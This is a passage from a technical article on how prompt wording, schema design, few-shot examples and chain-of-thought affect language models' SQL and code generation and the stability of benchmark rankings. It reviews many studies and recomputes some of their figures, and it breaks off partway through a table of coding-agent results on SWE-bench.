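Stream 3 has no clips, so it has no row in the table of pairs. The result lists only streams 1 and 2, with no error or empty line to show that stream 3 is missing. Claude could have started from the table of streams in the second design too, but the table of pairs seems to contain everything needed to answer the question.

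A third design keeps live streams in the same table as other live content, with a column for the type. Claude left out the filter on that column and returned about 2,000 extra rows. When asked for the streamers who had hosted the most live streams, Gemini made a similar mistake with this design. Other live content has no host, so Gemini's top result was an empty value with 2,000 streams.

These failures differ from prompt sensitivity as defined at the start, because the database itself changes as well as its description. No single query works on all ten databases, and some designs make the query harder to write. A person writing the query could forget the type filter too. But for someone who asks a question in plain English, the result is the same as with prompt sensitivity, because the answer depends on a design choice they never see.

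Some of the disagreement is sampling noise rather than an effect of the designs, because each model wrote only one query per question and database. For example, when asked which subscribers follow a creator who owns more than one channel, DeepSeek gave different answers on two databases whose relevant tables were identical. One query was right, but the other added up the channels of all the creators a subscriber follows, so it also returned subscribers who follow two creators with one channel each.

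Other errors came from missing facts about the data. Some queries returned nothing because they filtered on "clip" where the database stores "Clip". An annotated schema with sample values would have shown the capital letter.

For the retail business, Kanchinadam and colleagues also tested a fuller description of the same databases. They added the entity-relationship model to the prompt, with a short text explaining how the designer had turned it into tables. Averaged over the four models, disagreement fell from 28% with the CREATE TABLE statements alone to about 10%. The only question that all the models still had difficulty with was which items of clothing go with the most accessories. The query for one database gave five accessories for the top item and the query for another gave four, so at least one of the two queries was wrong.

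## Zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts

With the schema and the wording of the question fixed, a prompt can still differ in what comes between the question and the answer. The three prompts below ask for the same query:

```
Zero-shot
  Write one SQLite query that answers the question.
  singer(singer_id, name, country, age)
  concert(concert_id, title, year, singer_id)
  Question: List every singer with the number of concerts they gave.
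  Query:

Few-shot: the same prompt, with these lines before the question
  Question: How many concerts took place each year?
  Query: SELECT year, COUNT(*) FROM concert GROUP BY year;
  Question: Which singers performed in 2014?
  Query: SELECT DISTINCT s.name FROM singer s
         JOIN concert c ON c.singer_id = s.singer_id
         WHERE c.year = 2014;

Chain-of-thought: the zero-shot prompt, with these lines instead of "Query:"
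  First write down which tables you need, which rows the result
  must keep and what to count. Then write the query.
```

Like the query for clips per live stream, a correct query here needs a LEFT JOIN, which keeps singers without a concert. The zero-shot prompt contains only the task, so the model relies on patterns from its training.

The few-shot prompt adds a pattern for the model to copy. Both examples put bare SQL directly after "Query:", so the model will very probably start with SELECT rather than an introductory sentence that a script might fail to parse. The examples also contain an ordinary JOIN and a COUNT(*). If the model combines the two, its query will run without an error but omit every singer who never performed.

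The chain-of-thought prompt makes the model write its own text before the SQL, and every later token depends on that text. The prompt adds no facts about the database. If the model writes "keep singers who gave no concerts", a LEFT JOIN becomes much more likely, whereas writing "join the tables and count the rows" makes the wrong query almost certain.

### Choosing and ordering the examples

Examples help a little with SQL. *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (2025) added hand-written question-query pairs to the system prompt for a benchmark of multi-turn database questions. With three examples, GPT-4o's average score rose from 62.6 to 64.7 and Qwen2.5-72B's from 63.4 to 65.5. The gains levelled off after two examples.

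Those figures come from one set of examples in one order, and a different set or order could have changed them. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 and open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters on classification and generation tasks. Reordering the same examples changed performance about as much as replacing them all. An order that did well on a small development set performed nearly as well as the best order chosen with knowledge of the test answers.

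According to *OptiSeq* (2025), the best order for few-shot examples depends on both the examples and the model, and a model often gives different outputs for different orders while assigning those outputs similar probabilities. The sorting query and the subquery for the youngest singer were similarly close in probability.

Worked examples that closely resemble the question can mislead a model. *From Harm to Help* (2025) examined why worked examples sometimes hurt reasoning models and found that a model may treat a similar-looking example as the same problem and copy its steps. In the paper's illustration, the example and the question both involve the digits 1 to 8. The example splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18, and the model carried this approach over to the question, which was about divisibility by 22.

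The copied step in this illustration was correct, so the join example above shows more clearly how copying can do harm. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, and a number made from all of them is divisible by 11 only if the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. At most, the model failed to apply the requirement that the last digit be even.

The content of the examples also matters. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025) altered one feature of the examples at a time and found that removing descriptive variable names lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points, while code formatting mattered far less. *CL4SE* (2026) found that, for every model tested, examples with an explanation led to more correct programs than the same examples without one. Bare input-output pairs gave strong models little guidance and may even have added noise.

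Examples and reasoning can also interfere with each other. *The Curse of CoT* (2025), which did not test code, proposes that written reasoning weakens the pattern set by the examples because it separates them from the answer. Performance improved substantially when the researchers moved the reasoning text in front of the examples. In a prompt for SQL, examples that show only a query also conflict with an instruction to reason first, so a prompt that combines examples with reasoning should probably include the reasoning in the examples.

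### Five techniques in every combination

The most systematic test of prompt techniques for single functions comes from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, took 230 Python functions from 43 real projects and dropped nine whose own reference solution failed its tests. They then switched five techniques on and off:

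- two examples
- a request to think step by step
- a persona, a developer who follows best practices
- the function's signature, meaning its name and parameters
- a list of the available packages

Five switches give 32 combinations, and with 221 tasks that makes 7,072 prompts. GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small 22B answered each prompt three times at temperature 0.2.

GPT-4o did best with the signature and the examples, at a pass@1 of 57.5%, and worst with chain-of-thought alone, at 47.1%. The gap is about 23 of the 221 tasks. In a regression over all combinations, the signature and the examples improved correctness, although the effect of the examples was not statistically significant for Mistral. Chain-of-thought, the persona and the package list had no significant effect on any of the three models. Using all five techniques together did worse than using only the signature and the examples.

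The few-shot examples in this study are two statements about the requested function itself, in the form "If the input is X, then the output is Y", rather than the usual solved programs. One covers a typical case and the other an edge case. These examples are extra requirements, and so is the signature, which fixes the number and order of the arguments that the tests will pass in. Without the signature, models often guessed these wrongly, and the program crashed. When Khojah and colleagues read a sample of failed programs, they found that examples had helped mostly because the original description left out edge cases and formats.

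The two techniques that worked supplied missing information. The persona and the request for reasoning, which changed only the way the request was made, had little effect. The ten-point gap is therefore mostly another measure of the effect of under-specified prompts.

A template can easily introduce a false statement, as the package list did. Its introduction originally read "The function uses the following packages", but the list included everything the surrounding file imported, and models used packages they did not need. The researchers reworded the introduction to say that the model had access to the packages but did not necessarily use them, which reduced the problem.

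### Planning in sequences, branches and loops

Khojah and colleagues left the form of the reasoning to the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, had proposed controlling it. Their starting point was an old result in computer science: any program can be built from steps in sequence, branches and loops. They asked the model to plan in these three structures and to begin by naming the inputs and outputs. For a Python version of the youngest-singer task, such a plan might be:

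```
Input: singers: list of (name, age) pairs
Output: youngest: list of names
1: set lowest to infinity and youngest to an empty list
2: for each (name, age) in singers:
3:     if age is missing: skip this pair
4:     if age < lowest: set lowest to age, restart youngest with name
5:     else if age equals lowest: add name to youngest
6: return youngest
```

The indentation shows which steps the loop repeats. A numbered list in ordinary prose often doesn't make this clear, and a model that misreads where a loop ends will write an incorrect program even if the plan is correct.

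The method uses two prompts. One contains three solved examples and asks for a plan. The other contains the plan, warns that it may contain errors, and asks the model to check it and write the code. On HumanEval, the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT in March 2023 had the following pass@1:

| Prompt | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.7% |
| Three examples | 52.5% |
| Three examples with prose reasoning | 53.3% |
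| Three examples with structured plans | 60.6% |

Adding prose reasoning to plain examples raised the score by less than one point, while adding structured plans raised it by eight. Part of the structured method's advantage could come from the decoding procedure, because it used greedy decoding to write its code and the prose method sampled everything at temperature 0.8. Further tests suggest that the structures also help. The score was 55.7% when prose steps replaced sequences, branches and loops, and 55.2% when full pseudocode replaced the more abstract plans. Leaving out only the inputs and outputs lowered the structured method's score by one point.

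In the same study, the choice of examples changed scores by one or two percentage points, about as much as the whole gain from examples in *Rethinking Text-to-SQL*. Across three sets of example problems, scores ranged from 51.4% to 53.3% with prose reasoning and from 59.4% to 60.6% with structured plans. Scores varied by similar amounts when a doctoral student, a product manager and a developer each wrote the plans for the same problems.

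### Five strategies on six models

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and later ones benefit much less. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, compared five strategies on six Python benchmarks. Their models ranged from Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters to Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion, and included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5. The strategies were:

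- a zero-shot prompt
- the same prompt with "Let's think step by step"
- a plan that divides the task into subtasks
- a structured plan in the style of Li and colleagues
- a long chain of reasoning that includes self-correction

The paper reports that structured methods improve pass@1 by 5 to 12% on average, but that simply asking a model to think step by step lowers it. The table shows each model's average over the six benchmarks, in percent.

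| Model | Zero-shot | "Step by step" | Plan | Structured plan | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.6 | 44.7 | 49.8 | 49.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.7 | 46.5 | 55.2 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 56.8 | 55.1 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 56.9 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 60.0 | 54.3 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8 | 59.1 | 61.1 | 60.1 | 61.3 |
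| Average | 53.8 | 52.0 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

These averages are recalculated from the individual benchmark scores. The published table swaps the zero-shot and step-by-step averages for the two weakest models. With the correction, "Let's think step by step" raised the averages of those two models by about one point and lowered those of the other four.

The size of the harm is uncertain. The two Qwen3 models lost the most, and more than half of each model's loss comes from BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that require calls to software libraries. The two models have identical step-by-step scores on both BigCodeBench (14.19%) and HumanEval (85.98%), which may point to a copying error.

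The gains are smaller than the abstract suggests. On average, the structured plan added 2.8 percentage points (5% of the zero-shot score), the plain plan 3.9 (7%) and long reasoning 4.7 (9%). Nearly all of the structured plan's gain came from the two weakest models. For each of the other four, it changed the average by between −0.6 and +1.3 points.

Those small averages combine gains on one benchmark with losses on another. On MHPP, a set of 210 hard Python problems, structured plans raised the score of every model, by 9 points for GPT-5 and by 30 for the smallest Qwen model. On BigCodeBench, they lowered the scores of five of the six models. A plan made of loops and branches helps with an algorithm but does not specify which library function to call.

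The study also differs from a test of prompting in that the tested models did not write the plans. GPT-5-mini wrote the plain and structured ones, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, wrote the long reasoning. When GPT-3.5 Turbo worked from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the stronger model had already done the hard part, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's HumanEval score rose from 68.3% to 95.7%, the same as GPT-5's unaided score.

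Jin and colleagues tested plans written by two different models on a version of HumanEval in 12 programming languages. Structured plans by GPT-5-mini raised the average pass@1 from 71.9% to 76.7%, while plans by a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model lowered it to 69.2%. Both models used the same template, so the difference came from the quality of the plans.

### What the reasoning is worth in bits

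Jin and colleagues use a quantity from information theory to explain these results, the conditional mutual information:

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

X is the task description, C is the written reasoning, and Y is the correct program. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about the program after reading the task alone and subtracts the uncertainty that remains after also reading the reasoning. The result is the information about the program that the reasoning adds to the task description.

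Suppose that someone who has read the youngest-singer question thinks the sorting query and the subquery are equally likely to be right. These even odds have an entropy of 1 bit. A plan then proposes finding the lowest age and returning everyone who has it, which raises the probability of the subquery to 95%. This lowers the entropy to 0.29 bits, a reduction of 0.71 bits. The full measure averages this reduction over all possible plans.

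The idea explains why easy tasks gain little, since they have little uncertainty to remove. It also fits the plans written by GPT-5-mini, which supply knowledge that a weaker model lacks.

Mutual information does not fit self-written reasoning well. A model that writes its own plan has only the task and its training to draw on, so the plan cannot add information about the correct program. If the plan helps, it does so by giving the model more steps of calculation before it commits to code. Mutual information also cannot account for harm, because its average over plans is never negative, yet Jin and colleagues use it to explain why poor reasoning lowers scores. A language model tends to follow a bad plan that an ideal reader would ignore. Jin and colleagues did not calculate mutual information, and used pass@1 and token counts instead.

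### Reasoning under altered prompts

When a model writes out its reasoning, a small change in the prompt can affect that text as well as the code. The reasoning could also help the model recover the intended meaning of a garbled description. Liu and colleagues, whose scheduling example showed a model switching algorithms after a change in capitalization, tested which of these happens. They compared a prompt that asked for code alone with one that required a pseudocode section first, using the MHPP problems and 298 tasks from BigCodeBench.

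The two prompts did not differ significantly overall on the unaltered descriptions (p = 0.705). At temperature 0.5, pseudocode cut CodeLlama 13B's pass@1 on MHPP from 17.1% to 8.1%. With pseudocode, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B lost 4 points on MHPP but gained 3 on BigCodeBench, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B gained 1.4 points on MHPP. The paper rejects the hypothesis of no difference because the effect varied between models, but its test does not support that rejection.

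Liu and colleagues also tried a version of the prompt that warned that the description might contain typos or replaced words. Although the descriptions were clean, the warning raised Qwen's score for direct code from 26.2% to 32.4%, a larger gain than pseudocode produced at either temperature.

They then altered the descriptions in seven ways and measured the change in score as a share of the original score, counting gains and losses alike. The average change was 12.7% for direct code and about 13.4% with pseudocode, so reasoning made the results no steadier. The two prompts were sensitive to different edits, however:

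| Edit to the description | Direct code | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| Swapped letters | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Replaced letters | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Inserted synonyms | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| Replaced by synonyms | 16.3% | about 8% |
| Changed word endings | 10.1% | 22.1% |
| Translated and back | 10.3% | 6.4% |

The paper prints the pseudocode figure for replaced synonyms as 8028, evidently a misprint for something near 8.

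Liu and colleagues suggest that direct generation depends on key words, while reasoning depends on grammatical cues. That would explain why synonyms hurt direct generation and changes to word endings hurt reasoning. But the models solved so few tasks that small changes look large in percentage terms. With direct generation, DeepSeek-Coder solved 22 of 298 BigCodeBench tasks (7.4%), so gaining or losing two tasks is a relative change of 9%.

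To find where the reasoning breaks, the researchers recorded how uncertain the model was at each token and located the first sharp rise. They compared its position with three points in the output:

- the switch from reasoning to code
- the first mention in the reasoning of a name that the code uses at least twice
- the first structural keyword in the code, such as `def`, `for` or `if`

Without pseudocode, the first rise mostly came within the first tenth of the output. With pseudocode it could come anywhere, but it clustered around the switch to code and the first structural keyword. A Python function begins with `def` shortly after the code block opens, so these two points are hard to tell apart. The safest reading is that the model is least certain when it turns its plan into code.

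The edits hardly moved these points of uncertainty, but they changed the reasoning in three ways. In some cases it grew longer and repeated itself, so small mistakes accumulated before the model wrote any code. The most damaging change was when the reasoning switched between two interpretations and the code mixed them, for instance with mismatched variables. In the remaining cases, the reasoning got shorter and the model settled early on one solution, which helped if that solution was right.

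These patterns are of little use for predicting whether a particular program will fail. The type of change was statistically linked to the outcome, but only very weakly (Cramér's V = 0.094, on a scale from 0 to 1). Early uncertainty was no better a predictor, since its correlation with failure was at most 0.19 and was not statistically significant for any model.

### Models that reason without being asked

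Liu and colleagues left one model, GPT-OSS-20B, out of the comparison because it reasons before answering regardless of the prompt. Most leading models now do the same or can be set to. With these models, a zero-shot prompt with no instruction to reason can still produce thousands of tokens of reasoning, often hidden from the user.

Papers use the label "zero-shot" whether a model answers immediately, is asked to reason first, or reasons by default. *BAPPA* (2025), a text-to-SQL study, adds "Let's think step by step" to its zero-shot baseline only for models without built-in reasoning, because the phrase is not recommended for reasoning models. It also uses greedy decoding for models without built-in reasoning and temperature 0.6 for reasoning models. *ZAS-SQL* (2026), a zero-shot method for SQL, turns thinking mode off for its experiments, which include the 2026 models GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5 and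 Qwen3.6-plus. Zero-shot scores from different papers are therefore not comparable unless each paper gives the reasoning setting.

Asking a reasoning model to write out its reasoning seems to help little and may do harm. In Liu and colleagues' tests, requiring pseudocode lowered GPT-5-mini's pass@1 on MHPP from 55.2% to 49.0%, a loss of 13 tasks. GPT-5-nano fell from 21.9% to 17.6% on MHPP and from 8.1% to 6.7% on BigCodeBench. Both models may already have planned the program internally, which would make the pseudocode a second plan that the code had to follow. In Jin and colleagues' study of 12 languages, GPT-5 scored 85.5% with a zero-shot prompt and 84.1% with a structured plan from the smaller GPT-5-mini.

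*How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey for ordinary users, concluded that zero-shot prompting offers the best trade-off between results and effort for coding. The researchers based this on a single task, drawing a Christmas tree with Python, which they tested on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1. They judged the pictures by eye. The prompts also differed in difficulty, because the zero-shot prompt asked for a festive tree while the chain-of-thought prompt asked for an innovative one, in 3D if possible.

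The survey's other coding test ran the same three models on ten LeetCode problems, giving 30 programs per strategy. Zero-shot prompts produced 28 correct programs and chain-of-thought prompts produced 29. On the three hard problems, zero-shot prompts got seven of nine programs right and chain-of-thought prompts got all nine, but chain-of-thought took about 14 seconds per answer instead of 10. Its only failure was on a medium problem. A difference of one program in 30 is too small to show which strategy is better.

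A much larger test on a 2026 model suggests that adding text to a prompt can change how long a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, first alone and then surrounded by other material.

| Setting | Qwen3.5-27B: solved | Reasoning tokens | gpt-oss-120b: solved | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 87% | 22,837 | 89% | 10,666 |
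| Long extra input | 85% | 17,429 | 88% | 7,173 |
| Multi-turn conversation | 81% | 6,222 | 83% | 6,156 |

When the task was part of a conversation, Qwen3.5-27B wrote barely a quarter as much reasoning and solved 6 percentage points fewer problems. The added text did not contain solved examples, so this result does not show that few-shot prompts shorten reasoning. But few-shot prompts also put more text before the task, so a study that finds that examples hurt a reasoning model's results should check whether the model reasoned less.

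Some researchers now train models to decide when to reason. In *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* (2026), a model attempts each SQL question 16 times with a prompt for direct answers, and also with a prompt that requires reasoning. If all 16 direct attempts are right, the question becomes a training example of answering directly. If at least one is wrong and any reasoned attempt is right, it becomes an example of reasoning first. The training set excludes all other questions. The trained model then gets a single prompt that tells it to judge the query's difficulty before choosing whether to reason.

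The rule favours reasoning so strongly that it trains the model to reason even on a question that the model answers correctly 15 times out of 16 without reasoning and only once with it.

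## What happens to a model ranking when the prompt changes

People use benchmark scores mostly to compare models, and a new prompt changes a comparison only if it affects the models unequally. A template that lowers every model's score by five points leaves the ranking the same, but if it lowers one model's score by five points and doesn't affect its closest rival, the two may swap places. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation*, tested how often such swaps happen on code benchmarks.

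### Eight tasks with 100 templates each

The test covered ten open models with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024: three sizes of CodeLlama, Llama 3 and 3.1, Mistral, CodeGemma, CodeQwen, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. The eight tasks come from three benchmarks:

- CRUXEval has two tasks about reasoning on short Python programs. The model predicts an input in one and an output in the other.
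- TestEval has four tasks in which the model writes Python tests for a function as a whole, or for a given line, branch or path through it.
- CoderUJB supplies two Java tasks. In one the model decides whether a function has a defect, and in the other it writes a test from an issue report.

None of these tasks requires a complete program, but five require test cases, which are structured code. The CRUXEval tasks had 800 items each, and the other six had only 100.

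Pan and colleagues made 99 new templates for each task. They first split the original template into running text, tags (the words in section headings, such as ANSWER), the symbols around the tags, and the delimiters between sections. An edit could paraphrase text or a tag, change a tag's letter case, or swap the symbols or delimiters, but could not add or remove a part. GPT-4o supplied the replacements and, when an edit renamed a tag that the instructions mention, corrected the instructions to match. A script rejected paraphrases that strayed too far from the original meaning, and the researchers then read the rest. The new templates went through four or five edits on average.

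The table shows some of the largest changes between templates that differ by at most two edits.

| Task | Edit | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for a function | "Program under test:" put in capitals | CodeGemma 7B | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Tests for a function | The same | Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Tests for a path | "Your test method should begin with:" became "Initiate your test method with:" | CodeLlama 13B | 0.78 | 0.46 |
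| Tests for a path | The same | Mistral 7B | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Defect detection | Answers "A." and "B." became "Alpha." and "Beta." | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Defect detection | The same | CodeGemma 7B | 0.49 | 0.42 |

On tests for a path, CodeLlama led Mistral by 28 points with one prompt phrase and trailed it by 9 with the other. Pan and colleagues picked these out as extreme cases, so they show that a ranking can reverse but not how often it does.

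### How far single scores moved

To measure how much each model's score depends on the template, Pan and colleagues used two numbers. The Z-score is

Z = (x₀ − x̄) / σ

where x₀ is the score with the original template, x̄ is the average over all 100 templates and σ is their standard deviation. They call the variation substantial when Z is above 1 or below −1, which was the case for 24% of the 80 pairs of model and task.

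But Z measures where the original template lies within the spread, not how wide the spread is. When Mistral wrote tests for a function, its Z was 0.03, far below the threshold, yet the best template raised its score by 141%. Qwen2.5-Coder had a Z of 1.36 on input prediction, where the best template raised its score by 1%. The threshold is also easy to pass by chance. If the original template were a random draw from a bell curve, Z would fall outside −1 to 1 about 32% of the time, which is more often than the study found. Pan and colleagues also correlated Z with average performance and found no consistent pattern, but Z cannot be used to settle whether stronger models' scores vary less across templates, because it does not measure the width of the spread.

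The maximum improvement, which is the gain from the original template to the best one as a share of the original score, is more informative. The paper reports that 39% of the pairs could gain more than 10%, but the published values show 30 of 80, or 38%. Of those 30 pairs, 20 involve defect detection or one of two models, Mistral and CodeGemma. Outside defect detection, Qwen2.5-Coder never gained more than 2.1%.

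This measure, like Wang and colleagues' search for the best phrasing of each task, is biased upwards because it takes the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose that all templates for a task are equally good, and that with any of them a model always solves 40 of the 100 items, always fails 40 and has an even chance on the other 20. Its score averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. The best of 100 such scores will be about 5.6 points above the average, so a typical original template would appear to leave room for an 11% relative gain. TestEval runs at temperature 0, so results on the 20 uncertain items would vary between templates rather than between runs, but the best-scoring template would still have no advantage on new items.

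Pan and colleagues used an analysis of variance to check whether the differences between templates were just noise, comparing them with the differences between repeated runs. They ran output prediction five times at each of five temperatures. The template had a significant effect on all ten models (p < 0.00001), but temperature had a larger effect on every model.

This test shows that templates affect scores on that task, but the effect may be small, because each score is based on 800 items with ten answers each, enough to detect very small differences. The tasks with the largest apparent gains had 100 items, and the paper reports no such test for them.

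### Kendall's W by hand

Kendall's W measures how far several rankings of the same items agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Suppose four templates rank three models as follows:

| Template | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rank sum | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The average rank sum is 8. The squared distances from it are 4, 4 and 16, so their sum S is 24. With m templates and n models,

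W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)) = (12 × 24) / (16 × 24) = 0.75

If all four templates had ranked the models A, B, C, the rank sums would have been 4, 8 and 12, S would have been 32, and W would have been 1.

The agreement behind the W of 0.75 comes entirely from C's last place, and these templates don't show whether A or B is better. With more models, a high W can hide more disagreement. Suppose three of ten models are strong, four are average and three are weak, and the order within each group changes at random from template to template. W is then about 0.89, above the 0.85 that Pan and colleagues count as strong agreement, although any of the three strong models may come first.

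Their results were:

| Task | All ten models | CodeLlama (3 models) | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Qwen (2 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input prediction | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Output prediction | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tests for a function | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Tests for a line | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Tests for a branch | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Tests for a path | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
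| Defect detection | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Tests from an issue | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.71 |

Across all ten models, W reached 0.85 on six of the eight tasks. The paper emphasises the lower values within model families, but 0.85 is a much stricter threshold for a family of two. With only two models, W equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of templates that favour one of them. The Llama pair's 0.49 on tests for a line means that one model won with about 85 templates and lost with 15. To reach 0.85, it would have had to win with 96. The 0.06 on tests from an issue corresponds to a split of about 62 to 38, so a benchmark using one template for that task could easily have picked either model.

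On defect detection, the three CodeLlama models had a W of 0.01, the average for 100 random rankings. The models were probably guessing. The task has two possible answers, so tossing a coin would give an accuracy of about 0.5, typically varying by 5 percentage points on 100 functions. Pan and colleagues report accuracies between 0.42 and 0.58 for this task. Better templates would not make the ranking reliable, because the models have hardly any measurable skill to rank.

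### The best template for each model

Models differ in which templates work best for them, so benchmark designers cannot use one template that is best for every model. Pan and colleagues listed each model's ten best templates for a task. For each pair of models, they divided the number of templates on both lists by the number on at least one, so two lists with two templates in common score 2/18, or 0.11. The averages over all pairs ranged from 0.05 to 0.12. Two random lists of ten from 100 templates would score about 0.05, so the overlap was barely above chance.

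They conclude that good templates do not carry over from one model to another. Another explanation is that the top ten are largely a product of noise, in which case a model's list would change if the test were run again. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) supports this for general language tasks, including school mathematics. When only the random seed changed, the overall ranking of prompts often stayed similar, but a different prompt frequently came first. For code, comparing two runs of the same model would have distinguished between the two explanations.

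Differences between models probably play some part too. The phrase that lowered CodeLlama's score by 32 points on tests for a path raised Mistral's by 5, a gap that is hard to attribute to noise. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which did not focus on code, found that the best single training template was the same across models on only about 30% of datasets.

### Stronger models

Pan and colleagues also ran a small test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They used ten templates per task, favouring those that had changed the open models' scores most. On six of the tasks, no template raised any model's score by more than 4.2%, and GPT-4o mini gained at most 1.2%. The exceptions were defect detection, with gains of 20% to 33%, and writing tests from an issue, where the Qwen model gained 116%.

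Even so, W for these three models fell below 0.85 on five tasks. On two of them it was 0.75, the value in the worked example, where two models swap places and one always comes last. Rankings can be unstable even when gains are small, because a slight change in score can reorder models with nearly equal scores.

Cruz-Benito and Faro (2026), in *Qiskit QuantumKatas*, gave 16 models 350 exercises in Qiskit, a Python library for programming quantum computers. Each model answered under seven prompts. Three had no examples, three had 1, 3 and 5 solved examples respectively, and one was a chain-of-thought prompt. Each model's best pass@1 was at most 5.8 points above its average across the seven prompts. Cruz-Benito and Faro conclude that no model relies on one particular prompt.

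The table shows the top five. Some of the chain-of-thought figures come from subtracting the losses that the paper reports.

| Model | Best prompt | Average of seven | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 80.8% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.9% | 79.4% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.0% | 73.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 75.1% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 68.8% | 74.6% |

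The gap between a model's best and average scores doesn't show how it does on its worst prompt. With five solved examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by at least 7 points, but with the chain-of-thought prompt it lost by nearly 8. The top-ranked model also changed, but the margin was one task out of 350, which is too small to be meaningful with one run per prompt. The chain-of-thought prompt led to 245 programs that failed on an undefined name, compared with 61 for the five-example prompt. Cruz-Benito and Faro suggest that models lose consistency between their reasoning and their code.

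They advise readers to trust three broad groups of models rather than individual ranks. They also state that the confidence intervals of different groups do not overlap, but two intervals do overlap at the boundary between the top and middle groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro's interval runs from 69.8% to 78.8%, and that of Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the middle group, runs from 62.9% to 72.7%.

In studies outside programming, the models at the top and bottom of the ranking also keep their places while those in the middle change order. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts. The effect of the prompt on the overall score was about 14% of the difference between the models, but on one measure a model moved by ten places. A change of 0.01 to 0.02 in the score was enough to move a model in the middle of the ranking several places.

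*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single meaning-preserving edit changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases, mainly on multiple-choice questions. This figure counts a swap between two nearly equal models the same as a large reordering, and each prompt ran only once, so noise caused some of the changes. Padding the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines changed the order more than splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation. When prompts had no examples, rank correlations with the original order were 0.63 to 0.67 for the padding edits and 0.87 to 0.91 for the others.

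The most damaging change to individual words also lowered the scores of stronger models, by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, about as much as for the open models. But Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 1,037 law-school admission questions, and it answered 98.6% to 98.8% correctly whether it got no prompt, an expert persona or a fixed answer format. The results don't contradict each other, because that study changed only the instructions around the questions, and a model at 98% has little room to vary.

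A strong model can fail badly with one template. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether each of 154 contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. It was right 92.9% of the time with a zero-shot prompt but 53.9% with a few-shot one, because it answered yes to almost every clause when the prompt included examples. A ranking based on the few-shot prompt alone would have placed GPT-5.4 near chance on a task it does well without examples.

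### Coding agents

A coding agent is a model that works in a loop, reading files, editing them, running commands and trying again when something fails. Prompt wording could matter less for an agent, since it can notice a crash and repair the code, while a model that generates a program only once cannot.

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, tested this on 381 tasks from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues from public software projects. The original issues are long and formal. Most real requests to coding agents are short and casual, and 88% of the 718 the researchers examined contained little beyond the problem. They therefore shortened and rewrote each issue to resemble a real request, and ran seven models three times on both the original and rewritten issues. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

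| Model | Original issue | Realistic request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% |
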